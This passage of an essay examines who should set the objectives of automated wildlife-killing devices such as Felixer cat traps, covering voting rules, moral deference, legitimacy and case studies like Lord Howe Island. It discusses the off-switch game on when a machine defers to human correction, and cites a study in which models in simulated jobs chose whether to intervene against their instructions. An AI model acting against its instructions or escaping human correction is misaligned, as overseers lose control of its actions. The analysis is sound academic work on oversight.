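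Libert's group also gives a reason not to let a language model combine people's views on the spot. They tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring a chemical leak had to decide whether to intervene against its instructions. Rewording a scenario without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model took a given action by up to 99 percentage points. A published voting rule may be crude, but it gives the same result for the same ballots however the ranger words the report.

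Even if the machine has to choose, the agency could still show people the disagreement by publishing the ballots, the voting rule and the margin beside the setting. The advocates would then know that "kill" had won with 45 percent under a rule that ignored second choices, and they could campaign for a different rule.

### Agreeing on the rules without agreeing on the reasons

People sometimes settle on the same rule for opposite reasons. In New Zealand, the SPCA cares about cats and the Morgan Foundation became known for campaigning against them. According to The Spinoff's *We need to stop talking about cats and actually do something*, both groups joined vets and others in asking for laws requiring owners to neuter, register and microchip their cats. Such laws would mean fewer abandoned kittens and fewer dead birds, so neither group has to change the other's mind. Their agreement hasn't been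 enough to get the laws passed.

The most ambitious attempt at this for killing wildlife is Dubois, Fenwick and colleagues' *International consensus principles for ethical wildlife control* (2017). A panel of 20 experts met for two days and agreed on seven principles. People should:

- change the human behaviour that causes the conflict first, wherever possible
- have evidence that the animals are doing significant harm
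- set clear, achievable objectives and monitor the outcome
- minimise the harm to animals' welfare and the number of animals harmed
- take account of community values as well as scientific and practical information
- make each operation part of a long-term plan
- decide on the specifics of the case and not on a label such as "pest"

Much of this should suit both sides, since it overlaps with the conditions that Johnson and colleagues set for killing and with Wallach's principle of peaceful coexistence. An agency could turn several of the principles into conditions for arming a machine without choosing a value for w. Nobody could then load the poison without a record of the harm, a list of the alternatives tried, a target for the mammal's recovery and a review date.

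The principle about labels is hard to apply to a Felixer, which fires at anything it classifies as an untagged cat and can't detect whether that cat has ever eaten a threatened animal. Someone who interprets the principle strictly might allow the device only where most cats do serious damage.

The principles also leave the central dispute open, because they don't define how much harm is "significant" or settle whether protecting a species can ever justify killing a healthy animal. At the reserve, "kill" and "capture" could both satisfy them. Animal People Forum's *Rather Than Kill Animals "Softly," Don't Kill Them At All* accepts that the panel held a wide variety of views and calls the principles essential guidelines, yet it still describes humane killing for conservation as "incredibly inhumane". Both sides can endorse the principles and still disagree about such killing. Even with that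 dispute unresolved, the principles would forbid hunts whose only objective is a body count.

### What the losing side is owed

In September 2013, biologists from the US Fish and Wildlife Service began shooting barred owls in the Pacific Northwest to help the threatened northern spotted owl. They had killed 2,435 by the time Batavia, Nelson and Wallach wrote *The moral residue of conservation* (2020). The essay argues that conservationists ought to protect threatened species and also ought not to kill sentient animals, but they can't do both if the only way to save one owl species is to shoot the other.

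Some philosophers deny that such dilemmas exist. On their view, no one can be morally required to do the impossible, so once the right choice is clear, the other duty disappears. Batavia and her co-authors reply that saying someone "ought" to do something isn't always an instruction about what to do next. I ought to clean the house and I ought to wash the car, even if I have time for only one, because both are worth doing. In the same way, a stronger reason to save the spotted owl doesn't cancel the reason not to shoot the barred owl. *Moral residue* is what remains of the unfulfilled duty, and the fitting response is grief. The essay allows that a decision to kill may be defensible, whereas Wallach has stated elsewhere that all killing for conservation is unacceptable.

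This idea could make losing a vote easier to bear. If the volunteers win, they can tell the advocates that a cat's death is a real loss and that they chose it anyway. The advocates may reasonably answer that the cat is still dead, and that grief means little from someone who plans to kill another 42. The essay addresses this objection and rejects feeling bad as an excuse. It expresses the hope that grief will push people to look harder for ways to avoid the next killing.

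The volunteers therefore owe more than regret. With the better traps, even a manager who put a low weight on animal deaths would choose "capture", so funding trap research would be a practical way to honour the advocates' objection. Zhi-Xuan's group also mentions compensation as a way to reach fair agreement when somebody must lose, though it is easier to compensate the owner of a poisoned pet than a person who grieves for a feral cat. Batavia and colleagues think conservationists owe at least an acknowledgement to every animal they harm. To do this with an unattended machine, somebody would have to look through the photographs and report the deaths as deaths.

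Batavia and colleagues say that where killing rabbits in Australia does not achieve its purpose, continuing is "simply wrong" rather than a hard choice that leaves a moral residue. The volunteers can't claim to have made a tragic but defensible choice if they never find out whether the killing worked. They therefore also owe the advocates a count of the surviving cats and a promise to switch the machine off if the number hasn't fallen.

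## When should a system stop and defer, and to whom?

A trap that has caught a cat can hold it and *defer*, letting another party's judgement about the cat's fate replace its own. It could defer to its operator (such as the ranger who looks after the traps), to an expert (such as an ecologist or a vet), or to a settled policy (such as a law or an agency's written rule). The ranger can look at this particular cat but may be asleep, while the policy is available at any hour but can't account for anything the people who wrote it failed to foresee.

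### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* when a robot serves a person better by letting her stop it. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's objective is to do whatever is best by the person's values, but it is unsure what those values imply.

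Suppose the trap's software can't tell whether the ranger would want the cat killed. It gives a probability of 0.6 that she would regard it as a feral cat, in which case killing it is worth +10 to her. It gives 0.4 that she would regard it as a neighbour's pet, in which case killing it is worth −20. Leaving it in the cage is worth 0. If the ranger always judges correctly, the three choices have these expected values:

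- kill without asking: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- leave the cat alone: 0
- ask the ranger: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Asking is better because the ranger allows the killing only when it is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that asking a human who judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Asking is still better if the software is 99 percent sure that the cat is feral, but only slightly, yielding 9.9 compared with 9.7 for killing without asking.

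People make mistakes, however. If the ranger gives the wrong answer at a rate e, asking yields

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e

which beats leaving the cat alone while e is below 0.43. A ranger can therefore be wrong two times in five and still be worth asking. But if the software is 99 percent sure, asking beats killing at once only when she errs less than about 2 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. The same reasoning is dangerous when the confidence is misplaced. If the software reports 99 percent and the true figure is 60, it bypasses a good ranger and does harm on average. They warn that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

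They assumed that people make fewer mistakes as the stakes rise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls assumptions of this kind unrealistic and extends the result to any pattern of belief and error. The value of asking depends, for example, on the direction of the errors. It falls to 4.8 if the ranger wrongly spares a fifth of the feral cats, and to 4.4 if the ranger wrongly condemns a fifth of the pets.

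### Asking a ranger or an advocate

The game has only one human, and Hadfield-Menell's group left adding a second to future work. Suppose an animal advocate answered the trap's message instead. She values killing the cat at −10 if it is feral and −20 if it is a pet, so she always refuses.

| Who decides | Value to the ranger | Value to the advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the trap kills at once) | −2 | −14 |
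| The ranger | 6 | −6 |
| The advocate | 0 | 0 |

The ranger and the advocate each make no mistakes by their own values, but each is wrong about every feral cat by the other's. Requiring both to approve a kill gives the same result as asking the advocate alone, and letting either approve it gives the same result as asking the ranger alone. Even if the trap always defers, the outcome favors one side, because somebody chose that side when deciding who would get the message. Whether they were entitled to make that choice doesn't depend on how well the person they chose judges cats.

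Whoever writes a policy still has to make this choice, but the advocate can at least read the policy and object to it before a cat is in the cage.

### Are there moral experts?

If someone knew whether the cat ought to die, the trap could defer to that person and nobody would need to take sides. Some people know part of the answer. An ecologist can estimate whether stoats will multiply once the cat is gone, and a vet can judge how much the cat would suffer in an enclosure. In the podcast episode *Are there moral experts*, the philosopher Sarah McGrath distinguishes *impure* from *pure* moral deference. Impure deference is relying on an adviser's moral view because she knows more of the facts. Pure deference is relying on another person's moral judgement alone, when both people know the same facts.

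It is reasonable to defer to the ecologist only on factual questions. If she says "the cull should go ahead", she has combined a forecast with a view about how many cats a mammal species is worth, and her training covers only the forecast. The designer should ask her for the chance of losing the mammal under each setting and get the weight w, which reflects the value judgment, from somewhere else.

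There is also a good argument for pure deference. *Moral Deference* holds that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong, other things being equal, and that this sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. If a ranger gets 70 percent of hard moral questions right and an adviser gets 90 percent right, she triples her risk of acting wrongly by refusing to ask.

It is hard to find out who gets 90 percent right. Anyone can compare a weather forecaster's record with the weather, but nobody has a list of correct answers to moral questions. Cholbi argues that a moral expert must have and use knowledge of the correct or best moral theory. A designer who could tell which candidate had that knowledge would already know the theory and would hardly need the expert. Regan and the early Callicott both thought about animals for years, and they would have given opposite answers about whether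 the trap should kill.

Mintz-Woo (2025), in *How moral philosophers can help society*, suggests a more modest role for philosophers. He distinguishes *strong* moral experts, who know which moral position is correct, from *weak* ones, who know several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. He argues that philosophers can help as weak experts even if none are strong ones. For instance, a weak expert could warn the reserve's managers that a total ban on killing would also rule out traps in which a few animals die by accident.

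*MOREBENCH* (2025), a test of AI reasoning, offers some support for this view. Fifty-three people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote its criteria for good reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. To check the criteria, other experts wrote arguments about 30 of the dilemmas. The criteria distinguished good arguments from poor ones, but when two groups wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions, their average scores (0.53 and 0.55) did not differ significantly. This shows that experts can assess an argument without settling the question it is about. It doesn't prove that they can't identify the right conclusion, because the criteria were meant not to favour either one.

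Some philosophers think moral deference is second best even when the adviser is right. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2014) allows that people should perhaps almost always defer when learning a moral fact any other way would be a substantial burden, but holds that it would still have been better to reach the answer themselves. This objection doesn't apply to a trap, which has no moral understanding to develop, but it gives more reason to worry about a ranger who stops thinking about the cats because the agency's software always tells her what to do.

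### Disagreement between equals

Without an expert, the ranger might still learn something from people who judge as well as she does. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues that if you count an adviser as your *epistemic peer*, roughly someone as likely as you to be right, you should give the adviser's conclusions the same weight as your own. Otherwise you could come to believe you were the better judge just by noticing your disagreements and assuming the adviser was wrong in most of them.

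Suppose the ranger has a credence of 0.7 that killing the cat is right, and a colleague she considers her peer has a credence of 0.3. The simplest way to give both views equal weight is to average them to 0.5. If a justified killing is worth +10 and an unjustified one −20, the expected value of killing falls from +1 to −5, so a single conversation with her colleague could be enough to stop the ranger from shooting.

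Elga denies that his view requires people to suspend judgement about almost everything interesting because they have clever friends who disagree with them. One reason to doubt this consequence is that disagreements tend to come in clusters. A ranger and an advocate who disagree about cats probably also disagree about rabbits, hunting, meat and the value of species. If the ranger sets aside her views on all of these, she has little left by which to judge whether the advocate is her peer.

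McGrath argues that on controversial moral questions, we have no reason to think our opponents are more likely to be wrong than we are. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* replies that people who favour marriage equality and gender equality can now reject that claim about those issues. In the dispute over killing cats, it is harder to find a reason to think one side more likely to be wrong. Conservationists usually know more ecology, but that helps them only with the facts. Cat advocates could say that people who kill animals for a living have a motive for thinking it permissible, but advocates whose charities depend on donations from cat lovers also have a motive for thinking it wrong.

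### Don't know, don't kill

Caution seems the natural response when someone has thought hard about a killing and still can't decide. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) turns this into a rule. If a person knows that she doesn't know whether a living organism has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it or having it killed, unless she believes that "something of substantial moral significance" compels her to. His example is Douglas, who can't work out whether it would be wrong to kill a pig for dinner but does so because he likes the taste, even though he has plenty of other food he would enjoy.

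Guerrero's rule covers having an organism killed, so it applies to engineers as well as trappers. It fits COTSbot well. Starfish have no brain, so the designer of a robot that injects them might reasonably be unsure whether they matter morally. She would then need a weighty moral reason to go ahead, and protecting a reef probably qualifies.

Guerrero's rule is less helpful with cats. Most people in the dispute already agree that cats matter, but disagree about whether saving ducks justifies killing one. The rule addresses that question only through its exception, which allows a conservation volunteer to kill a cat if they sincerely believe that extinction is a moral disaster. An advocate who doesn't believe this wouldn't have killed the cat anyway. The rule would restrain someone who was unsure whether cats matter and shot them for fun, but it wouldn't change what either side does.

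The exception is also hard to program. One way to interpret it is by expected value. If there is a 50 percent chance that the pig matters, and killing a pig that matters is worth −100, Douglas needs a reason worth more than 50. People rarely have figures like these, so Guerrero prefers the looser test of whether the person believes she has decisive moral reason to kill, all things considered. But an engineer can't code "decisive moral reason" without supplying the figures.

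Guerrero considers the objection that his rule is too strict. A woman who is 95 percent sure that trees have no moral status doesn't know it, so she would be blameworthy under the rule for using paper without a weighty reason. He suggests that the rule could apply only to people who are less than, say, 80 percent confident, although somebody would have to choose the figure. Even if a designer investigates carefully and is blameless for getting the answer wrong, her machine still kills animals that it shouldn't.

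Guerrero's account of how much people must investigate is more useful to a designer. He thinks that the worse an act would be if one were mistaken, the more one has to find out first. He imagines a dogsitter who has read Descartes and believes that dogs feel no pain, so he keeps rolling a wheelbarrow over a sleeping dog's tail. The dogsitter hasn't opened the magazines on his coffee table that would correct him. By Guerrero's standard, an engineer who arms a starfish robot should read the research on whether starfish feel pain, while one whose robot only photographs them has much less need to.

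### Pausing a shot and pausing a programme

If Douglas eats vegetables instead, no other animal dies because of his caution. But in the invented reserve, if the cats are left alone, the mammal has a 60 percent chance of dying out within ten years. A cat's death and a species' extinction are both irreversible, so neither killing nor waiting is automatically the safe choice.

The risk of waiting depends heavily on how long the wait lasts. If the risk is the same every year, the reserve has about a 9 percent chance of losing the mammal in a year on "record only" and about a 1 percent chance on "kill". Suppose the managers plan to kill for ten years, at a total risk of 10 percent. Switching the poison off for one night raises that to about 10.02 percent. Switching it off for a year raises it to 17 percent and spares about four animals. Switching it off for five years raises it to 40 percent.

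A machine that is unsure about one cat should usually spare it, because the cat may well come back and killing it can't be undone. An agency that is unsure about the whole programme has less reason to stop everything. It could use the original cage traps for a year while it remains unsure, which would raise the ten-year risk to only about 12 percent and probably kill no more than one animal. It should also know what it is waiting for, because a year may be long enough to test a better trap but won't end a moral dispute that has lasted for decades.

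Pausing individual shots often enough pauses the whole programme. If the ranger dislikes killing cats and refuses every request, the reserve is effectively on "record only" without anyone having decided this. Setting the confidence threshold so high that the machine never fires has the same effect. The operator is the right person to stop a shot at what may be a neighbour's pet, but the agency should decide whether to stop or continue the programme, under a policy that states when to review it and what findings would end it.

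### Kidneys and coin flips

Software that defers only in hard cases has to recognise them. The best evidence on whether language models can do this comes from hypothetical choices about who should receive a kidney. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between two patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependents. One group of 62 people could also answer "flip a coin", and did so in 275 of 930 answers (30 percent). A second group of 60 had to choose a patient.

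Some people who chose a coin flip evidently favored one patient but still didn't want to make the decision. If every flip had meant that the patients seemed equal, splitting the flips evenly between them should have reproduced the answers of the group that had to choose. That split gives the more popular patient 77 percent of the vote, but those who had to choose gave that patient 83 percent. McElfresh and colleagues suggest other reasons for indecision, such as finding both options bad or each better in some way.

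Forcing people to choose can hide their indecision. In interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), several people handled hard comparisons by settling on one prominent feature. One said that "in a spot of indecisiveness" they had gone by how many years each patient would live. In a table of results, that choice would look the same as one based on a firm conviction that life-years matter most.

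Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave similar choices to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, asking each model 14 questions 60 times. When people had to choose a patient, 17 percent of their answers went against the majority. For the eight models with reported figures, the share was between 0.2 and 6 percent. In a separate set of questions, the models agreed with people when one patient was clearly the better choice, but often sided with the minority when the considerations conflicted.

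Dickerson and colleagues then added the option to flip a coin, and the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, but still much less than people did. The team also tried replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording had some effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the models rarely chose the indecisive option in any version.

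Training brought the rate at which the models chose a coin flip closer to people's, but did much less to make them choose it in the same cases. The researchers trained four small open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people, then tested them on other decisions by the same people. Before training, none of the four ever chose the coin flip. Afterwards they chose it often, but in more than 60 percent of those cases the person had picked a patient. They also missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had chosen the flip. Some of these errors may occur because human hesitation is hard to predict from three facts about each patient. Two simpler programs fitted to the same data predicted people's answers about as well as the best of the language models, with roughly 65 percent accuracy.

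Newer models may hesitate more, and none of these choices involved animals, but the results fit with other evidence. Dickerson's group cites earlier studies in which models did badly on questions with no determinable answer, and Bao and colleagues found that models rarely dealt openly with conflicts between stakeholders. Until someone shows that a model can recognise a hard moral case, a designer would do better to list the cases in which the trap must defer to a person, such as any cat with a collar, than to rely on a model to judge when it is unsure.

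She should also choose the undecided option carefully. A coin flip still gives one patient the kidney, and a trap that flipped a coin whenever it was unsure would kill half of the cats it was unsure about. "I need more information" is closer to deference, if somebody then supplies it.

### Can a person really check?

The off-switch game assumes that the human considers each request. Suppose the ranger has approved so many that she now approves everything without looking. Asking her is then worth −2, exactly as much as killing without asking, except that the records now show a person's approval for every death. If she looks properly at a share h of the requests and waves the rest through, asking yields

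6h − 2(1 − h) = 8h − 2

which is below zero when she looks at fewer than a quarter of them. The agency would then do better to leave every cat in its cage.

The number of requests makes this worse. The 20 Felixers in the South Australian trial recorded 1,067 passes in 41 days, or 26 a day, which a ranger could check in about nine minutes at 20 seconds each. At the same rate, 2,000 devices would record about 2,600 passes a day, which would take her more than 14 hours. If the devices sent only the animals they identified as cats, she would have about 80 a day to check, which would take less than half an hour. But every firing in that trial was at a cat, so she would soon come to expect that the right answer was always yes. If the agency then moved the devices to Tasmania, where the older models often mistook devils for cats, she would probably keep saying yes for a while.

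Deferring to a person also takes time. By the time a ranger responded to a Felixer's photograph, the cat would be gone. Asking before each killing works better with starfish, which move slowly, and with cage traps, which hold the animal. But a caged cat needs water, so the designer has to decide whether the trap should open its door, keep the cat until someone comes, or kill it if the ranger hasn't answered by morning. With any of these options, the trap stops deferring to the ranger at that point and follows the designer's policy.

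When a device has to act at once, people can review its settings before arming it, as rangers do by running a Felixer in camera-only mode, and review the deaths afterwards. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that systems keep a reviewable log of the times they decline to decide. A log of the ranger's answers would be just as useful, because it would show whether she had ever said no.

An agency could also slip in old photographs of animals it has already identified, much as airports add images of fake weapons to screeners' bag scans. This would measure the ranger's error rate e, which the off-switch calculation needs, but only for telling a cat from a devil or a stray from a pet. The agency has no photographs labelled with the right answer to whether a feral cat should die.

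## Who is entitled to set the objective?

Before a Felixer in New South Wales poisons a cat, a company, a regulator, several governments, a landholder and a ranger have each made part of the decision. Nobody has decided that this particular cat should die, and each party can say the others are responsible.

### Who decides what a Felixer kills?

John Read's companies developed the device and lease it out. Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023), in *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control*, describe the software that identifies cats as a "proprietary algorithm", so rangers can test what it does but can't see how it works. The lease includes software upgrades, according to WAFCWG, a Western Australian working group on feral cats, so the algorithm can also change. Read also co-founded the reserve that hosted the trial in the South Australian desert, as Arid Recovery notes, so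 he has been involved in making, testing and using the device.

Australia's pesticides regulator, the APVMA, controls which species a user may target. NSW EPA's *Pesticide Control (1080 Felixer Cartridge) Order 2022* (2022) limits lawful targets in New South Wales to the species on the APVMA's label or permit. The APVMA's *Sodium Fluoroacetate Final Review Report and Regulatory Decision*, on the poison 1080, describes publishing preliminary findings and inviting public comment before the regulator decides. But the APVMA's job is to judge whether a product is safe and works, and its remit does not include judging whether saving a bettong justifies killing a cat.

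Governments set the objective, if anyone does. Australia's federal government declared a "war on feral cats" in 2023, but the states apply the policy differently. *New Felixer Cartridge Approved to Control Feral Cats in Victoria* (Dempster) reports that Victoria allows the Felixer only against feral cats, on specified public land and with a permit. In Western Australia, an Indigenous ranger group also counted foxes as targets. *Using Felixers on Birriliburu* (Birriliburu Rangers, 2023) records that three machines targeted 5 of 12 passing cats and 4 of 8 passing foxes in five months. The same species can therefore be a target in one state but not in another.

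The remaining decisions are local. In New South Wales the landholder must consent in writing, and an officer must assess the risks before handing over any poison. The user must notify every landholder within a kilometre at least 72 hours ahead and repeat the notice every six months, but these neighbours have no vote. The user must also pass a course taught by the supplier, Thylation, so the company that leases out the machine also trains the people who decide when to arm it.

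| Decision | Who makes it | How open is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether feral cats should die | National and state governments | Public policy, which voters can challenge |
| Which species users may target | Pesticides regulator | On a label or permit |
| What counts as a cat | Maker | Proprietary software |
| Whether to use the device on a property | Landholder | Neighbours get notice |
| When to arm it and how strictly to set it | Ranger, after an officer's risk assessment | The notice to neighbours must give the dates of use but need not mention the setting |

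The order defines a Felixer by the companies that developed and supply it, not by its software version, so an upgrade could change which animals the machine fires at without anyone having to rewrite the order. No one has to state at any point how many cats they would kill to save one bettong.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that it makes little sense to ask whether an AI system is aligned with human values in the abstract. One has to ask whether it is aligned enough, for whom, and with what tradeoffs. LaCroix distinguishes the people on whose behalf a system acts from the people it affects. A land manager who wants fewer cats may find the Felixer well aligned, while a neighbour whose untagged pet wanders may not. Both groups consist of humans, so neither includes the cat.

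### A right answer and a right to decide

A decision is *correct* if it is the right thing to do. It is *legitimate* if the people who made it were entitled to make it and used a procedure that those who disagree have reason to accept. A jury that acquits a guilty man after a fair trial has made an incorrect but legitimate decision. A ranger who saves a species by secretly arming a trap against her agency's orders may have made a correct decision that she had no right to make.

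Legitimacy matters most when people can't agree on what is correct. If the rule were "whoever is right may act", the volunteers around the invented reserve could poison the cats and the advocates could smash the traps, each completely confident that they were right.

But there are things no procedure can authorise. A town can't acquire the right to poison a resident by holding a vote, even a unanimous one. Wallach's group thinks animals are persons, and on that view a vote can't authorise poisoning cats either. So a fair procedure can satisfy someone who thinks killing cats is a mistake, but probably not someone who thinks it violates the cats' rights. The second person might still obey the result, because she thinks a society where everyone sabotages what they abhor would be worse.

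### Makers and experts

The maker has a practical claim to set the objective, because someone has to choose a threshold before the device leaves the factory, and the maker knows best how it fails. But the maker also earns money when people use the device, and nobody affected by it can vote the maker out. A company is surely entitled to refuse to build something, as an engineer with Guerrero's doubts might refuse to arm a starfish robot, but that doesn't entitle the company to decide what everyone else has to live with.

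Scientists have a better claim, but only to set part of the objective. Like the ecologist a trap might query, they have authority over the forecasts but not over the weight w.

Even on practical questions, experts change their minds. A 1999 review compared four ways of dealing with rats and mice on Lord Howe Island, an Australian island in the Tasman Sea. The review recommended continuing to control them because eradication faced several major practical problems, including the people living there (Nixon and Harper, 2025, *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project*). But twenty years later, the island's managers tried eradication.

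### A majority of about eight

Lord Howe Island has about 450 permanent residents. Rats came ashore from a grounded ship in 1918 and probably wiped out five species of bird found nowhere else. The Lord Howe Island Board, a New South Wales state authority, manages the island. Islanders elect four of its seven members, and the state appoints the rest. The Board also controls all the land, which residents lease, so residents who objected to eradicating the rats were opposing their landlord's plan.

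The Board first proposed eradication in 2001. In 2012 the state and federal governments gave about A$9.5 million for it, and some islanders took this to mean the decision was already made. After strong objections to dropping poison from the air, the Board paused the plan in early 2014, and consultants spent months visiting residents. In May 2015 everyone on the electoral roll received an anonymous survey asking whether to keep and expand the existing baiting or move to the planning and approvals stage of an eradication.

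According to the Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project's website, 212 of the 299 people on the roll answered, and 52 percent chose eradication. That is about 110 people to 102, so about 37 percent of the roll chose eradication. The Board treated the result as a mandate to continue planning. It made the final decision in September 2017, after a further assessment of the risks to human health.

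The islanders disagreed much less about whether to kill the rats than about how to do it. In the same survey, 91 percent agreed that the island needed to deal with its rodents, and everyone the reporter spoke to for RNZ's *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication* liked the idea in principle. Many objected to the poison, the helicopters, and how the Board communicated. Both options on the survey involved poisoning rodents, so an islander who thought rats had a right to live could not choose an option that spared them.

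The Board had the support of a narrow majority but still lacked practical control of people's gardens. *The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication* (Harper, Pahor and Birch, 2020) describes mistrust of the Board, early refusals to let staff onto private land, and two legal challenges. The team dropped its plan to scatter poison by hand around houses and set out almost 19,000 bait stations, ten metres apart. A planning group rang each leaseholder before every round and worked out which staff the household would let in. These concessions were very expensive, but they probably did more than the survey to make the operation tolerable to people who had voted against it.

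In 2019 helicopters and ground teams spread the poison. The Lord Howe Island Board declared success too early, and surviving rodents turned up in 2021. Its *Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project* (2025) concludes that, after a second effort and a wide search in 2023, there are "almost certainly no rodents" left. Native birds, insects and plants have recovered strongly.

For anyone who accepts lethal control, this is good evidence that the decision was correct, but not that 110 votes were enough. The survey would have been an equally good or bad basis for acting if the rats had survived, as the mice did on Gough Island. The Board's own review recommends giving social effects the same weight as technical and economic feasibility, and working alongside residents rather than just informing them. Harper, who managed the ground operation, and his co-authors go further and want communities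 to lead future eradications on inhabited islands. Some communities could then choose to keep their rats.

### Should the whole public vote?

Residents have to live with the poison, but other people also have an interest in a species that lives nowhere else. The taxpayers of New South Wales, who helped pay for the eradication, had some claim to a say too. If they had all voted, though, the islanders' 212 responses would have counted for little among millions of votes.

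In November 2020, Colorado's Proposition 114 asked voters whether the state should reintroduce grey wolves west of the Continental Divide by the end of 2023. It passed with 50.9 percent of about 3.1 million votes, a margin of roughly 57,000. Support came mainly from Denver, Boulder and other cities east of the mountains, while most of the western counties where the wolves would live voted no. The state released the first ten wolves in December 2023.

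Ranchers could fairly complain that people who would never lose a calf had outvoted them. City voters could answer that wildlife belongs to the whole state, that much of western Colorado is public land, and that the measure required the state to compensate owners for livestock that wolves killed. This is a decent answer. Compensation made the majority pay for some of what it wanted, but it doesn't settle whether the ranchers should have had a larger say.

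Voters chose in the ballot to bring wolves back, but they did not decide when people could shoot them. State and federal wildlife agencies settled that later, and the federal rule lets a rancher kill a wolf that is attacking livestock. A vote can authorise a broad aim and still leave officials to set most of what this report calls the objective, including the limits on killing.

Elected governments can set the objective better than a single yes-or-no ballot can, because they can amend a policy, weigh it against other needs and answer for the details. But hardly anyone chooses a government for its policy on cats. Governments also answer only to their own voters, even when their decisions affect people elsewhere.

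In May 2009 the European Parliament voted 550 to 49, with 41 abstentions, to ban most trade in seal products, largely because of how hunters killed the seals. Europeans were surely entitled to decide what their shops sold, but much of the cost fell on hunters in Canada and Greenland, who had no vote. The law exempted products from traditional Inuit hunts, but Inuit hunters sold into the same market as other sealers and lost income when demand collapsed. When Inuit organisations challenged the ban, the EU's highest court ruled in 2013 that they had no standing to bring the case.

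Lynch and colleagues describe the commercial seal hunt in Atlantic Canada as sustainable and say the EU ban let animal welfare override Indigenous culture. They add that the EU is now reconsidering the rules as the interests of Indigenous peoples gain importance. A seal advocate could object that sustainability does not make a hunt any kinder to seals. Even so, the European Parliament could have given Inuit hunters a real part in writing the exemption, and might then have learned sooner that the exemption would not work.

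### Indigenous custodians and the IUCN votes

Indigenous peoples often claim a greater say in the decision than other residents. Many governed their land long before the agency that now manages it existed, and many never agreed to give up that authority. Their claim is strongest where a machine would operate on their own country. The Birriliburu Rangers chose where to put their Felixers and warned that small dogs would become targets near town. They also advised other groups to be patient about permits, which shows that the final authority lay with whoever issued them.

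Custodians can disagree with one another, and outsiders can pick the custodians who share their views. Being Indigenous also doesn't make someone correct about cats. But a community, like any elected government, can be entitled to make decisions about its land even if some of them are wrong.

They have less influence in larger forums. In October 2025, members of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), a global body of governments and organisations, met in Abu Dhabi to vote on genetic engineering. The technology could eventually be used to eradicate introduced animals without poison, for instance by making them infertile. Motion 133 called for a moratorium on engineering wild species, on the ground that the effects are irreversible and unforeseeable. Motion 87 proposed a policy of judging each application individually.

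The preparation was unusually thorough. According to IUCN (2025), a "Citizens' Assembly" trained and deliberated for a week and produced 80 recommendations, and two rounds of review drew more than 800 comments. The name is a little misleading, since the assembly consisted of representatives of 15 member organisations rather than ordinary citizens. The representatives were balanced by region, sex and type of member.

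Members adopted the policy and rejected the moratorium. Revive & Restore's *Innovation Wins* (2025), from a group that funds this kind of research, reports 88 percent support for the policy and a narrow defeat for the moratorium. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetic engineering, reports that the moratorium lost by a single vote. Because the two groups wanted opposite results, their shared account of a close vote is safe to believe, but the one-vote margin comes only from the losing side.

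The meaning of "one vote" also depends on how IUCN counts. IUCN's *Second Motions Working Group Update* (2025) explains that votes are counted in two groups, one of governments and their agencies and the other of non-governmental and Indigenous peoples' organisations. A motion needs a majority in each, so either group can block a motion that most members support. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–15 October 2025* (2025) lists 1,242 non-governmental organisations and 39 Indigenous peoples' organisations, so the Indigenous organisations make up about 3 percent of their group. Grist reported that Indigenous-led groups had lobbied for the moratorium. The Indigenous organisations could have swung a vote as close as this one, but were too few to block a motion by themselves.

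IUCN's new policy includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent, under which a project on Indigenous land needs the community's agreement before it starts. This gives the people whose land is at stake far more control than 39 votes.

### Who speaks for the cat?

None of these electorates included the animals. Children can't vote either, but courts appoint guardians to argue for their interests, and the same could conceivably be done for animals. Australia already does something similar in research. Its national code requires every animal ethics committee to include someone who is committed to animal welfare and doesn't work for the institution. A scientist needs the committee's approval to test a poison on cats, but a ranger doesn't need it to use the same poison in routine pest control.

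An agency could easily include a representative for animals when it sets a trap's objective. But one person can't represent all the animals, because their interests conflict. What protects a duck may kill a cat, and the representative would have to settle that dispute herself before she could speak for both. If cats and ducks each had a representative, somebody would have to decide how to weight their votes. Counting individuals would decide the Gough Island case in favor of the mice, while giving each species equal weight would make a common animal's life count for less than a rare one's, a ranking that compassionate conservationists reject.

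A cat also cannot dismiss an advocate who represents it badly. In *Zoopolis* (2011), the philosophers Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka try to avoid some of these problems by treating wild animals as something like sovereign nations, which humans have no general right to govern. This is a good argument against bulldozing a forest, but it is hard to apply on Lord Howe, where rats arrived by ship and ate the birds, because either species could be considered the nation.

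A representative for the animals still seems worthwhile even without the power to veto a killing, because they could require the agency to explain in writing why caging the animals would not work. On Lord Howe, a representative could have asked for a quicker poison, or at least an estimate of how much the rats would suffer. The agency might well have given a good answer, but it would have had to consider the question first.

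### What the AI companies have written down

An agency could also put a general-purpose AI model in charge of its traps. The model's developer would then have already made some decisions for the agency, much as the developers of the Felixer's software have for a ranger who uses the device. One difference is that AI companies publish much of what they ask their models to value.

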